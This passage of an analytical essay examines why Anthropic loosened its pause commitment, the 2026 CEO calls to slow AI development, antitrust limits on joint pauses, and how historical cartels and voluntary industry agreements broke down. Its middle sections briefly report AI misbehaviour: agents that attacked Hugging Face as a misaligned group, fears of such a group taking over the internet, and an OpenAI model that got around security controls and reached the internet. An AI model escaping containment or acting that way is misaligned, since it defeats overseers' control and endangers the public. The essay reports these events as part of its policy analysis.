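GovAI credits Anthropic with being more honest about what one company can do alone, but sees a risk that other developers will weaken their commitments in response. Both points are reasonable. If Anthropic was not going to keep the old promise, withdrawing it openly gave rivals and governments a more accurate idea of what to expect. But firms that match their rivals' safeguards would take the withdrawal as a reason to lower their own.

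Another commenter, on Mowshowitz's post, wanted people to judge revisions on their merits instead of assuming that any loosening is bad, and suggested that companies commit to a fixed public procedure for making changes. This would address a weakness, because Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. If a joint pause allowed same-day changes, a developer could drop its promise and resume training without warning its rivals. A notice period of several months would give them time to respond, which would help the pause last for the same reason that a short detection lag does.

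### Why did the policy change?

Anthropic's main explanation is that a careful developer cannot make the world safer by pausing alone. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer seemed to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. The new appendix fits this explanation well, because Anthropic still promises to delay when it has a clear lead or when its competitors are careful, and in those cases a delay would not let a careless rival take the lead.

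But concern about rivals does not fully explain why Anthropic changed its promise when it did. The company acknowledged in February 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and its 2025 policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if that happened. It could have kept the old promise and used that exception if needed. It must have had some other reason to act early, even if only that it preferred to change the rules before a crisis.

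One likely reason is that Anthropic's thresholds were very hard to measure. Its announcement gives the example of biological weapons. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not strong enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

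The threshold for automated research caused similar trouble. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The new policy did not solve the problem, and Anthropic adjusted its definition of a highly capable model in April and July 2026. In July it decided that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors kept the overall pace of progress steady. Both of the company's promises to delay depend on this definition, so each change affects when it would have to delay.

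This is strong evidence that measurement was a real problem, and it fits the experiments in which people stopped cooperating once they no longer knew where the danger began. But the measurement problem does not explain why Anthropic resolved it by loosening its promise. When unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, the company had previously applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and it could have kept doing so if they had remained affordable.

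Anthropic doubted that it could provide the necessary safeguards. It cites a RAND report which found that protecting a model against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. But under the 2023 policy, being unable to provide a safeguard was a reason to pause. The difficulty of the safeguards therefore explains why Anthropic expected the promise to become hard to keep, but not why it gave up the promise instead of pausing.

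The political climate could have made pausing alone look pointless. Anthropic had hoped that governments would respond as models crossed dangerous thresholds, so it would not have to act alone for long. By February 2026 it had concluded that US policy favoured competitiveness and growth over safety. With little prospect of rules binding its rivals, a pause by Anthropic alone might have lasted indefinitely.

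Anthropic does not list commercial pressure among its main reasons, although such pressure could have led to the same decision. In 2023 the company promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause in model training". Version 3.4 of its policy omits this promise, and the company's long leases now make a pause more expensive. The policy also acknowledges that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". A company under such pressure might write promises that sound demanding but seldom apply, such as those that depend on clear evidence that no rival is close or strong evidence that all rivals are careful. Such evidence would be hard to get in a secretive industry.

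Some evidence also counts against the commercial explanation. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose when it announced its training delay in November 2026. Investors evidently do not punish every delay. But this delay was short, investors may have been reacting to other news, and Anthropic was still private when it rewrote the policy.

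The most plausible account combines several of these causes. Anthropic expected that its thresholds and safeguards would soon require a pause, or at least that it would be unable to show that a pause was unnecessary. It then decided that pausing unilaterally would achieve too little to justify the loss. It is impossible to tell from the documents how much of that loss was influence over safety and how much was profit, because Anthropic argues that it needs to stay at the frontier to have that influence.

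### Was predictability a cause?

Anthropic's published reasons do not include how accurately it could forecast its returns. Kaplan mentioned "the rapid advance of AI" to *Time*, but that concerns the speed of progress, and his other point was about rivals.

Anthropic's leaders also believed in predictable progress well before they made the promise. Kaplan was the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), given weeks after the first policy appeared, Amodei said that computing power ultimately drove progress, and that it was growing eightfold a year and was unlikely to slow down soon. Because Anthropic held this belief both when it made the promise and when it dropped it, the belief alone cannot explain the change.

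Anthropic's ability to forecast revenue may have changed more than its ability to forecast model error. In 2023 it could already predict a model's error but had little evidence of what customers would pay. By 2026 it had large sales from which to project. If predictable returns did tempt the company to loosen its promise, it was most likely because revenue had become easier to forecast. But its sales were also larger and growing quickly, its rivals were stronger, and its models were closer to the danger thresholds, so no one can tell from its history how much predictability mattered apart from these other changes.

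Google has large profits from other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling AI, yet by April 2025 all three had made allowances for careless rivals in their policies. This suggests that developers want to avoid being the only careful one whatever their finances. However, the three companies read and imitate each other's policies, so they are not independent cases and comparing them helps only a little.

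## What happened when AI companies called for a joint slowdown in 2026?

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) said publicly that AI development should slow down. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had each held back some training, but they had acted separately. The only document that developers signed together set no limit on the speed of development.

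| 2026 | What happened | Who made a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| January | At Davos, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei say they would prefer to pause if others did | Nobody |
| July | Employees of frontier companies ask the US government for tools to slow development | Nobody |
| August and September | OpenAI holds back training after security failures | OpenAI, for as long as it chose |
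| 12 September | Amodei proposes pacing in three steps | Anthropic, on outside evaluators only |
| 12 September | Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorse the proposal | OpenAI, on outside evaluators only |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | The six companies, but not legally |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay and a waiting period | Anthropic, by its own decision |

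### Before the September essay

At Davos, Hassabis and Amodei had made slowing down conditional on others pausing too, so they could keep to what they had said without slowing down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement that 1,386 employees eventually signed, was a request to the US government and didn't ask the signatories' employers to slow down. One signatory commented that pacing would work only internationally, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

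OpenAI acted first, pausing its frontier training in August (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It also said it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. The slowdown was brief. By 11 September Astra was available, and demand was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

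Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Predictability matters for a joint pause because rivals can match a rule they know in advance, but have to guess how long an improvised delay will last.

At a staff meeting shortly before Amodei's essay, Altman raised the possibility of coordinating a pause with rivals, Siddiqui reports. Public pressure was also rising. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI, and congressional elections were less than two months away.

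### Nine hours in September

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of models could do. He feared that such a group could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months. Both reasons raise *c*, the harm from the danger in the two-developer game, and a higher *c* can turn the game from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Neither reason concerns how well developers can forecast their returns.

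Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) by studying them, so extra time would have helped little. He now thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

His first step was for every frontier company to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third was to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic did not promise to slow down if the second and third steps failed.

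*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts the replies to the essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. An hour later Musk wrote "Dario is right", and at 12.30 p.m. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Only Altman matched a specific measure, by promising to give outside evaluators access to OpenAI.

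Rivals could learn little from these endorsements about what each company would do. In the stag hunt from the first section, a developer that secretly plans to continue gets 5 if its rival pauses and 3 if its rival continues. It therefore wants its rival to pause just as much as an honest developer does, and has the same reason to praise a slowdown.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, made a similar point that night. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, people would know their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the leading companies.

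### What the companies did next

Altman said in an interview released the same day that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. This could have been a real sacrifice, since a share sale would have raised money for computing power. But OpenAI had large losses to explain to investors, so waiting may have suited it anyway. On 4 December, however, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told staff to put near-term revenue first while the company prepared to go public, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI：糟了，我成北美大豆包了*.

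Anthropic did not postpone its own share sale. Karpf had already pointed to this in September, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), as a sign of how far Amodei's concern went.

The companies' main joint act was the White House accord of 29 September, signed 17 days after they called for a slowdown. Six of them promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the agreement morally binding, but it created no legal obligations (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The supervision the companies agreed to could make a later speed limit easier to enforce, but it does not by itself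 slow anyone down.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

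At the same time, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic said it would experiment with waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using that model to help improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

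OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. In it, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which developers would raise as safety techniques improved. They also write that OpenAI hurt its competitive position when it temporarily stopped training and evaluating its strongest models in September, after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet.

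Two of the four companies that endorsed a slowdown also delayed training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes both delays but mentions none at Google or SpaceXAI. By early December, Google and SpaceXAI had had less than a week to respond to Anthropic's delay, but nearly three months to act on their own endorsements.

OpenAI stopped after its own models had broken out of their restrictions, when continuing would have been dangerous for the company and hard to defend in public. Anthropic stopped without such a trigger, so its delay is better evidence that it was willing to give something up. Neither company made its delay conditional on what the other did or asked for anything in return, so these were two unilateral pauses a few months apart rather than the start of a joint one.

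### How much time did the delay buy?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the figure comes from the group's own model of AI progress and assumes that Anthropic's other research continues. The group thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

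The two claims are compatible because they refer to different delays. Anthropic will start one training run six weeks later, while the world will reach dangerous capabilities two to three days later, since that also depends on the research that goes on in the meantime.

A simple calculation, not the group's own method, shows how a six-week delay can cost far less than six weeks of progress. If the next model would make AI research 6% faster than the current one does and it arrives 42 days late, researchers lose 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress. If it would make research 50% faster, they lose 21 days. The same delay therefore sets progress back more once AI is doing more of the research.

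Waiting periods have a larger effect in the group's model because they apply to every new AI model, so the delays add up. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty.

| Waiting period before a new model can help with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
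| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Even the longer waiting period would be much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September, and the training delay would provide less than 1% of that time.

Besides postponing danger, Anthropic wanted time to improve alignment and to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to copy a model. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, it was trying to raise the safety threshold while its largest training run stood still. If 100 extra people make the next model much harder to steal, the delay could be worth much more than two or three days. Outsiders don't yet have a good way to measure that.

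It is also hard to verify that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that an employee would expose a fake delay after such a public statement. Another thought that Amodei would not sacrifice trust for a small gain, and would be tempted to cheat only if superintelligence were a few months away. This is the last-round problem in repeated games. Because of it, a company's good conduct early in a race is weaker evidence of what it will do near the end.

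### The antitrust problem

US antitrust law lets each company decide how fast it works but restricts agreements between competitors. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually find deals among rivals to limit production illegal, whatever their motives. A safety argument may not help, because in 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the society's defence that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

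Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman, however, said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

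Anyone who challenged the September endorsements in court would have to show that the companies had an agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough even to get such a case started, because each may be reacting to the same events. The four public statements made on one day were similar, but they set no common limit on speed. A case would be stronger if the companies had also negotiated in private. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took his staff through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, which a plaintiff's lawyers would want to explore.

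The law tolerates vague public endorsements like these, which do little to hold a pause together. A detailed agreement might make a pause stable, but it would be much easier to attack in court. Developers would need a common limit, a way to check on each other and a credible threat to resume if somebody cheated. Price-fixing cartels need the same things, and courts treat them as evidence of a conspiracy.

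Governments could also protect companies without granting an exemption. Regulators could issue guidance on which conversations between companies the government would not challenge, but customers could still sue. A law that directly limited the pace of development would protect companies better, because they would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. In his November essay, Amodei moved toward this approach by proposing legislation with a mandatory waiting period.

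Antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint pause, but it doesn't excuse a company for failing to pause alone. Anthropic needed nobody's permission to delay its own training, and any of the other companies could have done the same.

### Developers outside the agreement

Even if the four companies had agreed on a limit, other developers could have kept going. Meta was not among the four, although some of its employees had signed the July statement. The participants worried most about Chinese developers. Berkowitz said that nobody in China had similar doubts, and Sacks argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up.

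Amodei accepted part of this argument. He wrote that companies in democratic countries could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which he put at rarely more than six to 12 months. Anthropic's six weeks would use up between 12% and 23% of such a lead if every US developer delayed by the same amount and China did not slow down. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days could use up about 30% to more than 80% of the lead if it postponed the automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, as the AI Futures Project estimates. Both figures are probably too high, because Chinese developers learn partly from American progress and would also slow somewhat.

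A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that American companies felt able to slow down because their lead over Chinese developers had grown. The American companies had made it harder for Chinese developers to train on the outputs of American models, and AI-assisted research was speeding up their own work. If so, the companies called for a slowdown when the threat from outsiders was weaker than usual, and they might stop if Chinese models caught up.

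Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time is needed to make the risk from AI very small. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and would resume slowly only if negotiations failed. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, and that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, so evidence about Chinese intentions alone would not settle the question.

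There was some diplomatic progress when the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. According to ABC News, he had ranked possible agreements by difficulty in September. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest, followed by testing models before release and then a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A hotline is easier to agree on than any of these because it limits nobody's development, though it could help each side avoid mistaking an accident for an attack.

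A Chinese developer would also have little reason to join on the terms offered so far. Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while it negotiates. These restrictions protect the American lead and give US companies more room to slow down, but they also mean that a joint speed limit would hold China in second place. Fudan University's summary of a report on pausing stresses that frontier laboratories in different countries would have to act under the same conditions.

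### Do leaders gain from a slowdown?

Critics accused Amodei of wanting a slowdown because Anthropic was ahead. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was making a case to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Goertzel (2026) said in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that the slowdown was designed to fail. Karpf argued that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest could not be aligned, and that outside evaluators would have little effect unless backed by government penalties.

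The charge is plausible for some of the proposals. Mandatory tests and audits cost a large company relatively little and might keep small ones out of the market. A speed limit on everyone would also make it harder for other companies to overtake the leader.

Palihapitiya's accusation is much less convincing as an explanation of the training delay, because a company that slows down alone loses some of its lead, the opposite of what he accused Anthropic of seeking. Sacks had said that voluntary pacing would test whether the companies meant what they said, and both Anthropic and OpenAI took a small step. The commenter RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic's position as consistent, arguing that if its leaders think AI is more likely to go well in their hands than in a rival's, it makes sense for them to ask everyone to slow down while refusing to stop alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second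 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this strategy also speeds up the race, because a company that stays in front to set a good example pushes its rivals to move faster.

The delay may also have cost less than it appears. Anthropic could probably put most of its idle training chips to other use, and OpenAI had been turning subscribers away when it held back training in September. Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, too late to affect the price it got for them. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the shares then rose by about 8%.

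Self-interest is not necessarily a reason to distrust a slowdown, because a joint pause that made its members worse off would not last long. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, every developer gains if all of them pause. It matters more whether the pause harms anyone else. Everyone benefits if the members gain by avoiding a disaster, but the critics have a point if the members gain because customers have fewer choices and newcomers cannot enter. The events of 2026 do not show which would happen, because the companies never agreed on a limit that would have kept a product off the market.

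## Which industry agreements broke down when breaking them paid?

AI developers have never signed a joint limit on development, so there is no record of how one ends. Companies in other industries have been making agreements to restrain themselves for more than a century. Of these agreements, economists have studied price-fixing cartels most closely. Cartel members agree to sell less or charge more than they would if they competed, and each could gain by secretly undercutting the others.

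### How long cartels last

Levenstein and Suslow reviewed decades of cartel research in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) and found average lifetimes of 3.7 to 10 years. They later studied 81 international cartels in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010) and 524 American ones in *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (2015).

| Cartels | Number | Average life | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| International, 1819–1964 | 23 | 3.8 years | 1 to 18 years |
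| International, 1888–1984 | 54 | 7.3 years | 1 to 29 years |
| Japanese exporters, 1967–1972 | 40 | 10 years | 1 to 19 years |
| International, convicted since 1990 | 81 | 8.1 years | Median of 7 years |
| Prosecuted in the US, 1961–2013 | 524 | 6.2 years | 1 to 41 years |

Cartels vary enormously in how long they last, which the averages don't show. A cartel in aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, collapsed after 11 months because one large producer wouldn't raise its prices. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before its first breakdown.

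These figures may be too high. Most of the recent samples contain only cartels that the authorities caught, and the authorities may never notice a cartel that fails within months. Some cartels also keep meeting long after they stop affecting prices. Even so, members were tempted to cheat from the start, and many resisted for years.

### Cheating, quarrels and newcomers

The 2006 survey compares the causes of breakdown in several samples of international cartels.

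| Cause of breakdown | 23 cartels, 1819–1964 | 54 cartels, 1888–1984 | 71 cartels, 1920–1939 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating and disagreement | 44% | 33% | 24% |
| New competitors or substitute products | 26% | 33% | 15% |
| War and other outside shocks | 30% | 50% | 42% |
| Antitrust charges | – | Counted as shocks | 18% |

The middle column adds up to more than 100% because some cartels failed for several reasons. The first row combines secret cheating with open quarrels over prices and market shares. Levenstein and Suslow could separate the two in 19 industries that researchers had examined in more detail. There, newcomers ended just over a third of the cartels, bargaining problems about a quarter, and cheating less than a tenth.

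In the sample of 81 cartels, the authorities ended almost 80%, and only six broke up mainly because of cheating. Members of many others cheated a little without destroying the agreement. Newcomers could do much more damage. Chinese producers' share of the world vitamin B6 market rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel's members abandoned their agreement the following year.

Some cartels had stopped being profitable before the authorities ended them. The French company Rhône-Poulenc belonged to one cartel in methionine, an animal-feed additive, and another in the chemical methylglucamine. The methionine cartel no longer had much effect on prices, and Monsanto had refused to join it. The methylglucamine cartel was profitable, and its two members controlled the whole world market. Facing punishment in a separate case, Rhône-Poulenc told investigators about the methionine cartel but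 not the methylglucamine one.

According to Levenstein and Suslow, cartels that punished members for cheating were more likely to collapse on their own than those that did not. Punishment may not have caused the collapses, since members mostly punish when an agreement is already in trouble. Cartels that had agreed in advance how to compensate members for lost sales were less likely to collapse. In the vitamin A cartel, for instance, a company that sold more than its share had to buy vitamins from the others at the end of the year.

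Theory predicts that agreements with more members are harder to sustain, but the evidence is mixed. The number of members had no clear effect in the sample of 81. *Are Cartels Forever?* (Polemis, 2024) examined 180 cartels from 50 countries and found that extra members shortened the lives of short-lived cartels and lengthened those of long-lived ones. Large cartels often coordinate through a trade association, which may explain how they survive. A pause could therefore still break down even if there are few frontier developers.

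### Changes that members could foresee

Older research mostly found that cartels do well where members can forecast demand, which is the opposite of what we would expect if predictable gains made agreements collapse. Levenstein and Suslow conclude from this research that predictable business cycles do not seem to undermine well-run cartels, while unexpected swings in demand and rapid growth do. Suslow's study of cartels between the world wars found that uncertain demand shortened their lives and mattered more than industry structure or the cartel's organisation. A British government survey from the 1940s described steady cartels in stable trades such as matches, electric lamps and quinine.

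Andrew Dick studied 125 legal American export cartels and found that they were more likely to end in downturns that members could anticipate, while unexpected changes had no clear effect. This fits Haltiwanger and Harrington's theory, in which a forecast of falling demand weakens a cartel but an equally accurate forecast of growth strengthens it.

Neither kind of change had a significant effect on the 81 cartels convicted since 1990, perhaps because the world economy was fairly calm while most of them operated. But Levenstein and Suslow also found no link between recessions and breakups in American cases from a half-century that included deeper recessions. Demand may have to change as sharply as it did in the 1930s to break up many cartels.

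This evidence is indirect, because the researchers measured changes in demand rather than how well a member could forecast its own gain from cheating. It does not support the idea that predictability breaks agreements, but it cannot rule that idea out.

The findings on growth are more worrying for an AI pause. The Japanese export cartels tended to be shorter-lived when demand grew faster. In Britain, George Symeonidis found that firms colluded most often in industries with moderate growth. He suggests that very rapid growth makes the future uncertain and attracts newcomers. AI is an extreme case of such growth.

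Cartels also broke up more often when their members had reason to want money sooner. The 81 international cartels were more likely to break up when at least one member earned too little to cover its interest payments, but market interest rates had no effect. In the American sample, high real interest rates made breakups more likely and firms' debts had no clear effect, though the available debt figures covered whole industries rather than just the cartels' members. A developer running out of cash might therefore break a pause even if it could not forecast what its next model would earn.

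### When restraint costs money

A cartel limits output to raise its members' profits, whereas members of a safety agreement give up profit to prevent harm. Suppose a company earns 10 a year under competition and 12 in a cartel. If the cartel collapses, the company loses 2 a year, and fear of that loss helps deter it from breaking the agreement.

In a safety agreement, the same company might earn only 8 a year. If the agreement collapses, its profit rises to 10, so the threat of a return to competition gives it no commercial reason to stay. It stays only if avoiding the harm is worth at least 2 a year to it, or if customers, employees or governments would make leaving expensive.

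Cartel lifetimes therefore probably overstate how long a pause would last. Members of a safety agreement do have one advantage over cartel members, who usually have to hide their agreements from the authorities. They can announce the agreement publicly, invite inspectors and shame a company that leaves.

Three agreements in which companies gave up business openly are closer to a pause.

| Agreement | What members gave up | Began | First major exit | Collapse |
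|---|---|---|---|---|
| US spirits advertising ban | Radio and television advertising | 1936 for radio, 1948 for television | Seagram, March 1996 | November 1996 |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Lending that conflicted with their climate targets | April 2021 | Goldman Sachs, December 2024 | October 2025 |
| Amazon Soy Moratorium | Soy from newly cleared Amazon land | July 2006 | The main traders' association, January 2026 | The same month |

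### Whiskey on television

American distillers stopped advertising on radio in 1936, soon after Prohibition ended. In the Christian Science Monitor article *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*, a spokeswoman for their trade body said the distillers were politically weak and grateful to have their licences back, so they offered the ban as a peace offering. They later extended it to television, which they treated as "radio with pictures".

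Distillers' agreement not to advertise on television lasted 48 years. They had known for decades that such advertising could be valuable, because brewers and winemakers were free to use it. They could not forecast their own gain precisely without running a campaign, but they could learn from their competitors' experience. If knowing roughly what one could gain were enough to break an agreement, this one should have failed much sooner.

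Seagram broke the agreement in small steps. In March 1996 it advertised its Crown Royal whiskey on cable television during a little-watched equestrian event, and in June it ran the same commercial on a broadcast station in Corpus Christi, Texas. A Seagram representative called the response there mild, with about 100 calls expressing mixed opinions, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*. Seagram was soon also advertising after 9 p.m. on a Boston-area station. By starting small, it could find out how the public and politicians would react before it risked much. It may have been more certain of the advertising's value than of how strong the backlash would be.

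Seagram's competitors joined it instead of punishing it. Another distiller, Sidney Frank Importing, soon followed, and by October 1996 most members of the trade body reportedly wanted to end the ban (Regulation, 1998). The trade body had abandoned the ban by mid-November, when the Minnesota Daily published a critical editorial, *Liquor industry ends era of responsible ads* (1996). The agreement therefore lasted only about eight months after the first known breach. By April 1998, Seagram's commercials had run in 51 television markets and 119 radio markets (Los Angeles Times, 1998).

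Seagram complained that the ban penalised spirits because beer and wine faced no restrictions (Los Angeles Times' *OTHER NEWS*, June 1996), but this had been true for decades. Distillers' sales had also been falling for 15 years, which gave Seagram a stronger reason to look for new customers and left it with less future business to protect. This slow decline does not explain why the ban failed in 1996 in particular, though the lost sales may eventually have become more than Seagram would accept.

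Politicians wanted the ban to continue, so political pressure cannot explain the breach either. President Clinton said Seagram had disappointed him, and the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission called the commercials "a troubling new development" (Los Angeles Times' *OTHER NEWS*, October 1996). Congressman Joe Kennedy, who had already proposed a law against such advertising, asked the commission to investigate, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Distillers had agreed to the ban when they feared for their licences, but 60 years later they were evidently willing to put up with criticism.

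The same pressure worked on NBC, which had more to lose. In December 2001 it became the first television network to drop its own refusal to carry spirits advertising, in a deal with the British company Diageo. The deal began with four months of messages about responsible drinking. The Reporters Committee reported that NBC cancelled the rest in March 2002 after members of Congress objected. NBC could presumably forecast its income from Diageo much more accurately than Seagram could forecast its extra sales, but it still gave up the money.

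### Banks and net zero

The UN-backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 with 43 banks and grew to more than 140. Members promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to publish interim targets. They chose their own targets and could still lend to oil companies, so the agreement was less strict than a ban.

A bank could predict much of what it would gain by ignoring its climate targets. It knows the interest and fees on a loan before it signs, and the large banks had served oil and gas companies for decades before they joined. The gain from serving these companies rose in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy prices and oil companies made record profits. Some American banks reportedly threatened to leave that year over stricter climate rules and the legal risk they created, but stayed after the organisers softened the rules.

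The legal and political risks of belonging to the Net-Zero Banking Alliance then grew. In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general began investigating six large American banks over their membership. Republicans in Congress argued that such climate alliances might break antitrust law. Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024, and Goldman Sachs left the alliance a month later. Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan had followed by 7 January 2025, before Trump took office. Canada's largest banks left later that month.

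The timing of the departures fits political and legal pressure much better than it fits the returns on lending. Energy companies had been far more profitable in 2022, when the same banks stayed in the alliance. A president hostile to climate policy had just won an election, so changed public opinion may have contributed, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the political threat. Most of the departing banks said they would keep their own climate goals, so leaving the alliance did not immediately free them to lend more. However, Wells Fargo dropped its goal of net-zero financed emissions in February 2025.

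In April 2025 the remaining members tried to save the alliance by voting to relax the requirement to align their lending with a limit of 1.5°C of warming. HSBC left in July anyway, and Barclays and UBS left in August. Barclays said the alliance no longer had the membership to support the bank's plans because most of the global banks had left. Each departure made membership less useful and more conspicuous for those who stayed, and in October the members voted to close the alliance after four and a half years.

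### Soy from the Amazon

In 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign linked soy in animal feed to the destruction of the rainforest, the main soy traders in Brazil agreed not to buy soy from newly cleared land in the Amazon. The agreement was initially for two years, but the traders renewed it repeatedly and made it indefinite in 2016. Satellite images showed which fields farmers had planted on cleared land, so a trader could not easily break the agreement in secret.

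A trader that broke the agreement could buy from more farms, including some that had cleared land legally, since Brazilian law lets landowners in the Amazon clear part of their property. The gain was unusually easy to estimate because soy has a public price that changes daily, traders can use futures contracts to fix the price of a later sale, and they knew the cost of shipping. Traders were less certain how many European customers they would lose.

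Soy prices reached a record in 2012 and nearly matched it in 2022, but the traders kept the agreement. This is the clearest of the three cases against the thesis, because much of the gain from breaking the agreement had been visible and predictable for more than 19 years.

The soy moratorium failed after Brazilian authorities made membership expensive. Farmers had long complained that foreign customers and traders were imposing rules stricter than the law. In October 2024 the state of Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy producer, passed a law withdrawing tax benefits from companies that joined such agreements. In August 2025 Brazil's antitrust authority also ordered the traders to suspend the moratorium, saying that competitors were coordinating their purchases, but appeals delayed the order.

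The tax law took effect on 1 January 2026. Within days ABIOVE, which represents the largest traders, announced that its members would withdraw. They left together, so none had to fear that a rival would gain by leaving first. Individual traders could still refuse soy from cleared land, and some of their customers still wanted them to, but they no longer had a common rule.

The loss of tax benefits explains the timing better than public opinion does, because European buyers still cared about deforestation. It also gives the thesis some support. In the autumn of 2025 the traders faced an antitrust case whose outcome and cost nobody could predict, and they stayed in the agreement while they fought it. They left when they faced a tax bill that they could calculate in advance and that had a definite starting date. But the tax benefits may have been worth more to them than the fines they feared,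 in which case the size of the loss alone would explain their decision.

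## Which industry agreements lasted, and what kept members in?

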